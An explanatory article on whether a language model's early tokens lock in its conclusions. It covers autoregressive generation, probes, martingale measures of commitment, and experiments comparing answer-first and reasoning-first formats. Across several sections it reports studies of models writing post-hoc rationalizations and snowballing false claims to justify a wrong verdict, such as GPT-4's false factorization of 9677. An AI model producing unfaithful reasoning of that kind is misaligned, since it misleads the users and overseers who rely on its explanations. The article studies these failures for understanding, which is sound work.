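# How early tokens lock in conclusions when a language model generates text

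## Background: how a language model writes, and what a locked-in conclusion would be

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it produces a response one small unit at a time, and each new unit depends on the question and on everything written so far. When the response gives reasons for its answer, those reasons may not have produced the answer. The first words of the response may settle the conclusion, so that the reasons after them only justify it. The conclusion may also be settled earlier, in the numbers the network computes before it writes any reasoning. In both cases people say that the model has "locked in" an answer, and the phrase covers at least four different claims.

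### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the example of un, der and stand, which may each be a token. This lets a model build rare or compound words from common pieces. Developers usually build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text and makes that pair a new symbol. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) applies it to the string abcababc. Replacing ab with d gives dcddc, and replacing dc with e then gives ede. On English text, the algorithm produces a vocabulary of about ten thousand tokens, in which most common words are single tokens. A model therefore normally writes a verdict such as "Yes" or "No" in one step.

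At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the next-token distribution. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the response. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the whole response is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · … = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The prefix is the prompt plus the response so far, which is everything to the right of the bar in each factor. Writing text from left to right by this rule is called autoregressive generation.

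A token is then chosen from the distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. Near zero, sampling amounts to greedy decoding, and raising the temperature makes rarer tokens more likely to be chosen. Greedy decoding can miss the response that is most probable as a whole. Suppose "No" has probability 0.6 as an opening and "Yes" has 0.4, but the best continuation of "No" has probability 0.3 and the best continuation of "Yes" has 0.9. The full response that begins with "Yes" is twice as probable (0.36 against 0.18), but greedy decoding still writes "No". With sampling, the same prefix can lead to different answers on different runs. Researchers use this in resampling, where they generate many continuations from one prefix and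 count how often each answer results.

Neither method goes back. Once a token is in the prefix it stays there, and every later factor conditions on it. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats this as the main structural weakness of autoregressive generation, because an early error can spread through all the reasoning after it, and proposes a system that erases doubtful segments and samples them again. Ordinary generation has no eraser. It does allow retraction: nothing in the chain rule prevents a model from writing "No. Wait, that factorization is wrong, the number is prime." The "No" remains on the page and the response still ends on the opposite verdict. So the permanence of tokens does not, by itself, make conclusions permanent. (Diffusion language models, which refine a whole block of text together, fall outside this description.)

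A user or developer can also write the opening of a response, called a prefill, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* explains how this works for Claude models. Claude 4.6 and later models do not support prefills, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from the software vendor Agno.

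### Inside the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks built as a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector of numbers per token and puts out another, mixing in information from earlier positions. These vectors are called activations. At the top of the stack, a matrix turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary item, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities (*Latent Thoughts Tuning*, 2026). One trip through the stack is called a forward pass.

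*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes text generation as a chain of events: token history, model state, token scores, token selection, next token. With the network's parameters fixed, the history determines the state and the scores, so chance enters only at selection.

A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits what it can work out before it writes anything. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer prompt makes the calculation wider but not deeper, and that the model can get more sequential steps only by writing a token and feeding it back in. They prove that on certain tasks, which they call serial, no transformer can exceed a certain accuracy without the content of its written reasoning, regardless of its training. One such task is multiplying a long list of elements from a mathematical group. Small transformers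 that wrote down the running product solved this task at every length tested, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the written products.

Despite that limit, a forward pass can help predict tokens beyond the next one, and training rewards it for doing so. *A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that models store information for tokens several positions ahead. An early activation could therefore hold a conclusion that the text has not reached yet.

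To look for such a verdict, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads information from activations. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses activations at the last token before the reasoning starts. Its probe is a direction w, the average activation over questions the model went on to answer "yes" minus the average over those it answered "no". The closer a new activation points along w, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". The usual score is the AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case ranks above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

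An accurate probe establishes only a correlation. To test for a causal effect, the researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of w to its activations while it writes. They then check whether the answer flips more often than it does when they add an equally long vector in an unrelated direction.

### Two orders of answer and reasoning

Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before or alongside its answer. It began as a prompting trick, with phrases like "Let's think step by step", and has become a standard part of training. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes reasoning models as trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before they act or give a final output, and rewarded mainly for the outcome. This reasoning is often separate from the visible response. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude's thinking arrives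 in separate blocks before the response, and the response draws on that thinking even when the user never receives its text.

This means the first tokens of a reply may come late in the text the model generates. A reply that opens with "Yes" can look like a snap verdict even when the model wrote thousands of tokens of reasoning before it.

Call the question x, the answer a and the reasoning r. In an answer-first format the model writes the verdict and then explains it; in a reasoning-first format it does the reverse. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes both as two-stage draws, which correspond to these products:

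Answer-first: p(a, r | x) = p(a | x) · p(r | x, a)

Reasoning-first: p(r, a | x) = p(r | x) · p(a | x, r)

In the answer-first product, the answer is conditioned only on the question. If the answer is one token long, the model produces it in a single forward pass at the end of the prompt. The explanation is then conditioned on that answer, whether it is right or wrong. In the reasoning-first product, the trace is conditioned only on the question, and the model can use the whole trace when it answers. The probability of an answer a to a question x is then an average over every trace r the model might have written: p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · p(a | x, r).

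In theory, the order should make no difference. Both products describe the same joint probability, and if a model's distributions were exactly consistent, an answer-first explanation would be a draw from the reasoning traces that lead to that answer. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* that a text has the same total probability regardless of the order in which it is factorized, then checked this by training 27 small GPT-2 models on neuroscience papers. Models that read forward and models that read backward agreed closely but not completely, while models that read in scrambled order differed from them substantially.

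Their experiment used a separate model for each order, so it is only indirect evidence about a chat model that answers in two formats. The network's fixed depth is a more direct reason to expect the answer-first verdict to differ from the average over traces. The traces take many forward passes, while the model has to produce the answer-first verdict in one. By the theorem of He and colleagues, a single pass cannot match the average on a serial task.

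### Four claims under one name

Papers define post-hoc reasoning differently. Cox and colleagues call reasoning post-hoc when the model's answer is determined before the chain of thought. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) adds the condition that the explanation plays no causal part in the decision. The second definition is much stronger, and evidence that the answer was determined beforehand does not show that the explanation played no causal part.

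In 2023, GPT-4 was asked whether 9677 is prime. It wrongly answered no and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as proof (the product is 9685). Zhang, Press and colleagues report the case in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), and found that GPT-4 rejected 13 as a factor when they asked about it separately. On their three sets of yes/no questions, GPT-4 and the ChatGPT of the time gave their answer in the first token more than 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models generated false claims because those claims fit the answer they had already written.

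The example most directly shows that later text depends on earlier text. The chain rule builds this dependence into every autoregressive model, though its strength varies. Dependence does not make the answer predictable. If "Yes" and "No" each had probability one half as the first token, the whole explanation would depend on which one was drawn, and an observer could not predict the draw from anything before it. Shkolnikov makes the same point with a guessing game in which a user asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", and later asks what the number was. If decoding is greedy up to that last question and random afterwards, the model's state before the final reply is identical in every game. The replies can still name different numbers, so no game-specific choice existed before the number appeared.

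A second claim is that the eventual answer is predictable early. Most four-digit numbers are composite, and a model might answer "not prime" for nine in ten of them by default. An observer who always guesses "not prime" will then predict the model's answer correctly nine times in ten, even if neither the observer nor the model has tested 9677 for factors. In the extreme case of greedy decoding, the prompt fixes the whole response, so anyone with a copy of the model can predict the verdict perfectly by running it, even if the model only reaches that verdict in the last line of a long division.

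Probes need the same caution, because they may pick up something other than a decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, puzzles with several candidate answers, and read its activations just before the reasoning first named a wrong candidate. A probe for the candidate about to appear was right 97% of the time. At the same positions, a probe for the final answer was right 22% of the time, against 19% for guessing. This result is not a general rule, since the final answer was easier to read than the upcoming candidate with a different model, task and type of probe. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction for written-out arithmetic, where an answer may be readable from activations before the model's own output favours it.

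The third claim is that the answer is computed early, meaning the model is already in a state from which it would give its eventual answer if it had to answer now. Forced answering tests this by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer at once. A model may well have stored the fact that 97 is prime, and perhaps that 9677 is. But Zhang and colleagues note that, for large enough numbers, standard conjectures in complexity theory imply that no single forward pass can determine whether a number is prime, so the claim fails for those numbers when the verdict is in the first token.

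A model can compute an answer early and still change it. Cox and colleagues ran five small instruction-tuned models on four kinds of yes/no question. When they replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers flipped in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, which suggests that the models mostly did not need the reasoning. Flips were more common when they inserted reasoning with a deliberate mistake, and exceeded 50% for every model on questions about anachronisms. Similarly, a model that would have answered "Yes" straight away when asked whether 9677 is prime might make a division error, write that 41 divides it, and end on "No". Commitment is the point after which the answer no longer changes, so it can come after the model first computes the answer. Researchers measure commitment in more than one way.

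The last claim is that the later reasoning has no effect on the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, report such stretches in reasoning models. After a sharp transition to a stable answer, further steps don't change that answer's probability. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, propose testing whether a step is causally relevant by negating it. For 9677, one could replace the line "41 leaves a remainder of 1" with "41 divides it exactly" and see whether the model still answers "prime". Written reasoning that justifies an answer already fixed by something else is called post-hoc rationalization.

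Reasoning can have no effect on the answer even when the model hasn't settled on one early. A model could fill a page with divisions, ignore them, and pick "Yes" or "No" at random at the end, in which case no answer would have existed before the pick. Reasoning that does affect the answer can still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what actually produced the answer. Barez and colleagues also require faithful reasoning to disclose every critical cause, and a chain of divisions that affects the verdict on 9677 can still leave out a hint in the prompt that affected it too.

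## Theory: defining and measuring when an answer is settled

When a model answers a yes/no question by sampling, let Mₜ be the probability that its response will end on "yes", given the prompt and the first t tokens of the response. M₀ depends only on the prompt, and by the end of the response Mₜ is 1 or 0. An answer is settled to the extent that Mₜ is close to 1 or 0, and the tokens that settle it are the ones that change Mₜ.

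### How much each token settles

On average, no token moves M. The model draws its next token v with probability p(v | x, y₁ … yₜ), so the law of total probability gives

Mₜ = Σᵥ p(v | x, y₁ … yₜ) · P("yes" | x, y₁ … yₜ, v) = E[Mₜ₊₁ | x, y₁ … yₜ]

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) describes it as a fair game, in which a player's expected holdings after the next round equal their current holdings.

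Write p for M₀ and Dₜ for the step Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁. Each step has mean zero whatever came before it, so the product of two different steps also averages zero. The variance of the whole change is then the sum of the average squared steps:

E[D₁²] + E[D₂²] + … = p(1 − p)

The right-hand side is the variance of the final value, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. This variance is fixed, and each token of the response accounts for a share of it.

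Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use the same identity to test whether people revise their beliefs rationally. In their example, an observer watches two tosses of a fair coin and tracks the chance of two heads. If the tosses are heads and then tails, the belief moves from 1/4 to 1/2 to 0, and the squared steps add up to 5/16. The sum is 5/16 for both sequences that start with heads and 1/16 for both that start with tails, so the average is 3/16, which is 1/4 × 3/4.

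Suppose a model answers first and p = 0.60. With probability 0.6 it writes "Yes", and M rises to 0.95, because it later retracts one "Yes" in twenty. With probability 0.4 it writes "No", and M falls to 0.075. The average is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.075 = 0.60, which equals p, as it must. The average squared step is 0.6 × 0.35² + 0.4 × 0.525² ≈ 0.184, and the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The first token therefore accounts for about 77% of the variance, and possible later retractions account for the rest.

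Suppose instead that the model reasons first, still with p = 0.60, and that its opening word moves M to 0.61 or 0.59 with equal chance. The squared step is 0.0001, about 0.04% of the total. If every later token also moved M by 0.01, M would take 2,400 tokens on average to reach 0 or 1. In real reasoning the steps vary more in size, and resampling experiments have found single tokens that move M sharply.

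These shares measure causal effects because the prefix and activations before the draw are the same whichever token is drawn. The gap between 0.95 and 0.075 can therefore come only from the token and its effect on later text. For the same reason, a prompt with p = 0.60 cannot contain a verdict specific to one run. Shkolnikov illustrates this with a guessing game and uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as proof that the choice existed earlier.

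Researchers estimate M by resampling. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the potential of a partial chain of thought as the probability that the model will go on to reach the correct answer, and estimates it from 128 continuations. With that many continuations, the standard error at M = 0.60 is about 0.04, which is small enough to detect a few large steps in M but too large to detect a single step of 0.01.

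Bachmann and colleagues also prove that, among responses that end correctly, the expected potential never falls from one token to the next. They interpret this as a sign that reasoning accumulates evidence, but selecting responses by their outcome is enough to produce the rise. In the answer-first example, M averages 0.60 after the first token across all responses, and about 0.91 across those that end on "yes". A rising average over correct responses is therefore not evidence that their reasoning was good.

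M is a martingale by construction because it comes from the model's own sampling probabilities. The confidence a model states in words may not have this property, and *Martingale Score* (2025) tests for it by regressing the change in a model's stated belief on its initial belief. A positive slope means a model leaning towards "yes" tends to lean further that way after reasoning, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) also treats the martingale property as a condition that a model's beliefs about an answer may or may not meet.

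### A predictable answer may still need computing

If M is near 1 at the start, the answer is predictable, but the reasoning is not necessarily a rationalization. Suppose a model always tests whether 9677 is prime by dividing it by the 25 primes up to its square root, and makes a mistake in one of every hundred responses. M₀ is 0.99, yet the model may be unable to reach "prime" without the divisions. A second model might have memorized that 9677 is prime and write out the same divisions without using them to reach the answer. Its M₀ could also be 0.99, and resampling would give the same curve for both models.

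Bachmann and colleagues make this point about stretches of reasoning where the potential stays flat. Such a stretch might contain a long multiplication that the model always gets right but cannot skip. The variance shares measure where chance enters a response, so a reliable calculation gets a small share even when the model needs it. Telling the two models apart requires removing or altering the divisions, as in forced answering.

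Greedy decoding is the extreme case. Without random draws, M is exactly 1 or 0 from the prompt onwards, so p(1 − p) is zero and there is no variance to share out. If a researcher cuts a greedy response after ten tokens and lets the model continue greedily, it will give the same answer again, because from any point on its own greedy path the model picks the same tokens as before. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that this result is a tautology. The repeated answer is not evidence that the model had committed by the tenth token, since a cut at zero tokens would return the same answer.

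### Measuring commitment from the odds of each answer

Zhang, Chen and colleagues avoid the tautology by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers at each point in the response. They list the strings that would state each answer, such as "Verdict: yes" and "Verdict: no", and compute how probable the model makes each of them as the very next text. S(yes) is the logarithm of the total probability of the "yes" strings, and S(no) is the same for "no". The difference is the log-odds:

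δ = S(yes) − S(no)

If we consider only these two outcomes, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^−δ). A δ of 0 is an even split, and a δ of 2 gives "yes" a probability of about 88%.

Answer onset is the first token at which a fixed text-matching rule can extract the answer from the response. Commitment time is the first token before onset at which δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2, provided that δ does not favour the other answer again before onset. The lead is the number of tokens between the two.

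δ differs from M, the chance that the model will answer "yes" after writing the rest of its reasoning, because δ compares the answers as if the verdict came next. M stays constant throughout a greedy response, but δ changed sign about four times per response in the study's main task.

The researchers ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on 352 problems with greedy decoding. Three sets of 96 problems asked whether the sum of four numbers is even, and differed in their wording or answer words. A fourth set of 64 asked whether a + b is greater than c + d. The model had to fill in a five-line template, with intermediate results first and the verdict on the last line. On average, the verdict came 37 to 54 tokens into the response. The mean lead was 17 to 20 tokens in the three parity sets and 31 tokens in the comparison set, where δ had usually settled within the first few tokens.

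The parity figures overstate the lead. The median there was only 9 or 10 tokens, so a minority of long leads pulled up the mean. The fourth line of the parity template also states whether the total is even or odd, but the text-matching rule registers the verdict only on the fifth, so most leads include some tokens written after a reader could see the answer. In a stricter rerun with tighter formatting, the mean lead fell to between 3.5 and 4.7 tokens on parity, hardly more than the label in front of the verdict, and to 13.7 on comparisons. The comparison set is therefore the better evidence that a preference can settle before the text shows it.

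An answer could settle early and still be wrong. The model got 10 of the 64 comparisons wrong, and in 8 of those δ had settled on the wrong answer an average of 19 tokens before the verdict.

Commitment in this sense can also be hard to recognize as it happens. A simple rule that declares an answer once δ has a magnitude of at least 2 and has kept its sign for three tokens predicted the final answer in 95% of comparisons but only 51 to 52% of parity problems, which is no better than chance. Early in a parity response, δ was often large and then changed sign, as expected if the model needs the sum before it can tell odd from even. Rules fitted to earlier responses were right 90 to 100% of the time in the stricter rerun, but on parity they did not declare an answer until about two thirds of the way to the verdict.

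A linear readout recovered δ from the activations at one layer with a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 in the parity sets. When the researchers trained the readout on the other formats and applied it to the reworded prompt, the correlation dropped to about 0.4. When they steered the model at the greatest strength they tried, δ moved by an average of 0.115 in the intended direction, while the average distance to an even split was 2.58. The favoured answer flipped in 1.6% of cases, and no written answer changed in a small test. Steering this weak was unlikely to change many answers, so the experiment leaves open whether the preference that δ measures drives the verdict. Zhang, Chen and colleagues do not claim that it does, or that the text after commitment is rationalization.

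### Too little computation before the answer

Answering first may hurt accuracy in two ways, which Zhang, Press and colleagues distinguished in their 2023 paper on snowballing. The model has to give an answer before working it out, and the text that follows then tends to agree with that answer.

Theorists study what a transformer can compute without writing out its work by comparing it with circuits, which are networks of logic gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that reasonably small circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve with the same number of layers for any input length. A few layers of gates can compute what one transformer layer computes. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision can therefore solve only problems in TC⁰ if it writes no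 chain of thought.

Writing tokens before the answer lifts this limit. The class P contains the yes/no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input. An idealized transformer that can write polynomially many tokens before answering can solve exactly the problems in P. In the proof, the written tokens record the computation so far, and the model reads them to work out its next step. Complexity theorists believe that P is much larger than TC⁰, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that whether the two are equal was still an open question in August 2026.

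The number of tokens a transformer writes before answering affects what it can compute. If that number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer stays within TC⁰. Li and colleagues show in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that a number proportional to the input length is enough to track a long series of reshufflings of five objects, a task that many researchers conjecture to be outside TC⁰. The base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is about 10, so, very loosely, an introductory clause of about 10 tokens before the verdict adds little to what the model can compute from a 1,000-token prompt.

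The theorems describe what a network with the best possible parameters could do as inputs grow. Merrill and Sabharwal note in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that the limits also apply to trained models, but training may fail to produce a model that uses the extra steps effectively. No result of this kind rules out that a model has stored the answer to a small problem.

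All the computation before the verdict counts, including reasoning that the user does not see. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes another way to do this computation, in which a model takes additional sequential steps internally without putting them into words.

### The pull of a stated answer

A model can also go wrong by answering first even when the problem needs very little serial computation. In a puzzle from *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), a pen and a pencil cost $2.50 together, and the pencil costs $2 more than the pen. The prompt asks for the price of the pen first and an explanation afterwards. Subtracting $2 from $2.50 gives $0.50, but the right answer is $0.25. If the model opens with $0.50, that figure becomes part of the input for everything it writes next. The paper uses an existing term, self-delusion, for errors that carry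 forward because a model's own output becomes part of its input.

Zhang, Press and colleagues attribute the pull of an early answer to training, which teaches models to continue a text consistently. In ordinary writing, reasons for "no" usually follow a "No", so a model tends to write such reasons even after a "No" it sampled by chance.

*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found a related effect in two models. The last digit of a sum or product depends only on the last digits of the inputs, so earlier mistakes should not affect it. Yet the models often got it wrong when they wrote out the whole result, and did better when given the correct earlier digits. The paper tentatively suggests that a model's internal state can encode that the text so far is wrong, and that the model then continues with more wrong text.

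The example with p = 0.60 separates the two problems. Suppose "yes" is correct. The lack of computation shows up in the 40% of responses that open with "No", and the pull shows up in the low value of M after that opening, 0.075. Without any pull, the model would be equally likely to end on "yes" after either opening. The first token would then account for none of the variance, and opening with "No" would not make the final answer less likely to be correct.

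These problems have different remedies. Reasoning before the verdict supplies the missing computation. Zhang, Press and colleagues suggested countering the pull by training models on responses that state a wrong answer, withdraw it and then give the right one. They also suggested beam search, which extends several openings and compares the probabilities of the longer texts. Beam search could have found the more probable response, which began with "Yes", in the Background's example of greedy decoding. They could not test it because OpenAI's interface did not support it.

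### Do errors compound with every token?

Reasoning first does not fully remove the pull, because a wrong intermediate step stays in the prefix just as a wrong verdict does. Some critics of autoregressive models go further and treat every token as a new chance of failure. If each token is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, then n tokens are all correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At e = 1%, that probability is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attributes this argument to 2023 work by the neural-network researcher Yann LeCun and a 2023 paper by Dziri and colleagues.

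Taken literally, the formula is hard to reconcile with what models now do. Bachmann and colleagues note that reasoning models regularly use 128,000 tokens on difficult mathematics questions. Even at an error rate of one token in 10,000, a text of that length would be free of errors only about three times in a million, yet models do solve such questions.

One reply is that tokens are not equally risky. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, studies put the share of tokens that depend on distant context at 5 to 10%. These key tokens include factual claims and logical operators, while grammar and nearby text largely determine the rest. With k key tokens the probability of a correct response becomes

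P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If 9 tokens in a 100-token response are key, each with a 1% error rate, and the others are never wrong, the probability that the whole response is correct is 91%. It would be 37% if all 100 tokens had a 1% error rate. If the number of key tokens, k, stops growing as responses get longer, this probability levels off. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the error rates for key and other tokens together on one benchmark.

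The formula also assumes that any error makes the whole answer wrong, but models can correct themselves later in a response, and many errors don't matter. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), which treats compounding errors as a serious problem, still counts an output as acceptable if it is close enough to the reference. For code, it measures closeness by the number of failed tests.

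A more abstract defence is that, by the chain rule, any distribution over texts factorizes into next-token probabilities, so a sufficiently powerful autoregressive model could represent one in which every long proof is flawless. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) replies that this shows only what such a model could express. The compounding argument is about how a model might fail to carry out a plan while generating. Neither argument determines how large a trained model's errors are.

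In the simple form of compounding, errors are independent, so one at token 1 is no more likely or harmful than one at token 900. Early errors matter more only if they make later errors more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model of this effect. The failure probability at each step is a baseline q plus a constant c times the sum of all earlier failure probabilities, which works out to q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹ for step t. With q = 1% and c = 0.05, it reaches about 11% by step 50. Earlier steps have more influence because they contribute to more of the later sums. The paper offers the formula only as an intuition and does not fit q or c to data. It also assumes that c is never negative, so the formula can't represent a mistake that prompts the language model to check its work more carefully.

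Arbuzov and colleagues give a different reason why early tokens matter. They argue that most mistakes have no effect on later text, but after a mistake on a key token, the model continues fluently in agreement with it. In an answer-first response, the verdict is a key token that comes before all the other text.

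## Experiments on order: answering first or reasoning first

The simplest way to study an early verdict is to ask a model the same questions in both orders, answer first and reasoning first, and compare the results. If researchers score the first answer the model states, the explanation after it cannot change the score, so lower accuracy in the answer-first format points to too little computation before the answer. To see how the stated answer affects what follows, they have to look in the later text for false explanations that support the verdict or wrong verdicts that the model never withdraws.

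### The first comparisons

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested whether worked reasoning helps simply by activating relevant knowledge. If it does, it should help whether it comes before or after the answer. They gave LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, a few solved examples followed by a new question. The examples contained only the answer, the reasoning followed by the answer, or the answer followed by the reasoning. The table gives the percentage of questions LaMDA answered correctly.

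| Task | Answer only | Answer, then reasoning | Reasoning, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 6.5 | 6.1 | 14.3 |
| Simpler arithmetic problems (MAWPS) | 43.2 | 43.6 | 57.9 |
| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 59.5 | 63.0 | 85.8 |
| Joining the last letters of two words | 5.8 | 0.0 | 77.5 |
| Tracking a coin through several flips | 49.0 | 50.2 | 99.6 |

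Reasoning barely improved accuracy when it came after the answer. When it came first, it helped most on the letter and coin tasks, where each step is easy but the answer takes several steps. In another control, the researchers replaced the reasoning with a row of dots as long as the equation for the problem. The dots gave LaMDA extra forward passes but no intermediate results to use, and it scored 6.4% on GSM8K. The benefit of reasoning first apparently depended on the content of the written steps. These results measure only accuracy, so they cannot show whether a stated answer shaped the explanation after it.

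Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, got more mixed results when they compared explain-then-predict prompts with predict-then-explain prompts on questions about short texts. Across four models and three datasets, explaining first was more accurate in 7 of the 12 combinations. The strongest model, text-davinci-002, gained 5 to 6 percentage points from it on every dataset. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, dropped from 59.4% to 41.8% when it had to explain first on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Written reasoning helps only if it is good enough, and models in 2022 often wrote reasoning that was too poor to help.

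Ye and Durrett also checked the explanations. In one of their datasets, a question might ask who hangs out with a student, and the passage would say that Mary hangs out with Danielle and that Danielle is a student, among several irrelevant facts. The researchers used fixed rules to judge whether each explanation supported the model's answer and whether it agreed with the passage. The figures are percentages of explanations.

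| Model | Supports the answer (explained first) | Supports the answer (answered first) | Agrees with the passage (explained first) | Agrees with the passage (answered first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 47.2 | 81.2 | 77.2 | 64.0 |
| GPT-3 | 64.8 | 83.2 | 59.2 | 52.4 |
| InstructGPT | 64.8 | 95.2 | 72.8 | 51.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | 85.2 | 96.4 | 91.6 | 83.2 |

When the answer came first, all four models wrote explanations that fitted the answer more often, and the passage less often, than when the explanation came first. This is consistent with a stated answer pulling the explanation towards it. InstructGPT did not show the same pattern on harder questions that combine two paragraphs. There, its answer-first explanations supported the answer less often than its explain-first ones (82.0% against 91.2%) and were also less factual. The table also shows that an answer can depend only loosely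 on the reasoning before it, since fewer than half of OPT's explain-first answers followed from the explanation it had just written.

### Snowballing false claims

In 2023, Zhang, Press and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 and ChatGPT get locked into an answer they give first. They wrote 500 yes/no questions for each of three tasks: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. Both models nearly always answered yes or no before giving any reasoning. On average, GPT-4 got 16.6% of the questions right and ChatGPT got 39.9%.

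Random guessing would have got half of the questions right. But a model with the wrong default could fail almost every time, because every number in the prime test was prime and the right answer to every question about senators and flights was "no". Too little computation explains why the models could not work out the answer in one forward pass, but not why they favoured the wrong answer.

Whenever a model answered wrongly, it went on to justify the answer. The researchers extracted the false claims from these justifications and asked the same model about them in a new session. GPT-4 recognized 87% of its false claims as wrong, and ChatGPT recognized 67%. The false factorization of 9677 was one example. In another, GPT-4 wrote that 10733 is 3 × 3577 (the product is 10731), then denied in the new session that 3 divides 10733. It also named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who had attended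 the University of Pennsylvania, but in the new session it said he had attended Bowdoin.

These results count against the simplest explanation, that the models had the facts wrong. They are weaker evidence that the verdict caused the false claims. Every claim the researchers asked the models to check was false, so a general tendency to answer "no" would also have produced a high recognition rate. A cleaner test would use a prefill to change the verdict while keeping the question the same.

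Zhang and colleagues also added "Let's think step-by-step" to the questions, which moved the verdict to the end. Error rates then fell to zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on the prime questions and at most 30% on the flight questions. This improvement would be expected if the answer-first errors came from a lack of computation. But the reasoning still contained false claims. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors involved a claim that the model could recognize as false when the claim was presented separately. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that there were three flights out of city E when there were two, then invented a third to complete the list. The word "three" had the same effect as a wrong verdict in an answer-first response.

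### Order matters more for some questions than for others

Later chat models often did about as well in either order. In *Order Matters in Hallucination*, Xie (2024) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions asking for either the answer or the reasoning first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 72.5% on a logic test when it answered first and 72.4% when it reasoned first. Order mattered more on MMLU, a broad exam with questions from mathematics to law. Reasoning first raised Llama 3.1 70B's MMLU score from 76.4% to 82.1% and Gemini 1.5 Flash's from 71.4% to 76.9%. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, three of the four models did slightly better when they answered first.

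Answering first and reasoning first can produce similar accuracy but different answers to many questions. The two orders led to the same answer on 66% to 90% of questions, depending on the model and the test. Order may not explain all of the disagreement, since two runs of the same prompt can also differ.

Two of Xie's examples show how the order can change an answer. When Claude answered first, it wrote that Nigeria had not won a Nobel Prize. It then mentioned that the Nigerian writer Wole Soyinka won the literature prize in 1986, but explained that the prize went to him as an individual, not to the country. When it reasoned first, it mentioned Soyinka before giving a verdict and answered that Nigeria had won. Both responses mention Soyinka's prize, but Claude discounted it only in the one where it had already written "No".

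In the other example, reasoning first led to the wrong answer. Asked when to watch out for vampires, Claude correctly chose the option that vampires aren't real when it answered first, but chose "at night" when it reasoned first, working through vampire stories. Xie suggests that step-by-step reasoning can lead a model away from common sense. In contrast, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that a conclusion-first prompt cancelled the benefit of a reasoning template on a question about a car wash.

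Multi-step arithmetic produces much larger gaps. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, hid three or four numbers in a passage of about 1,000 tokens and asked for the value of a formula such as (X + Y) × Z. Qwen2.5-7B, a small autoregressive model, solved 91.8% of these problems when it reasoned first and 29.4% when it answered first. The contrast with Xie's findings fits the idea that order matters most when a model needs intermediate results, though the two studies also used models of very different sizes.

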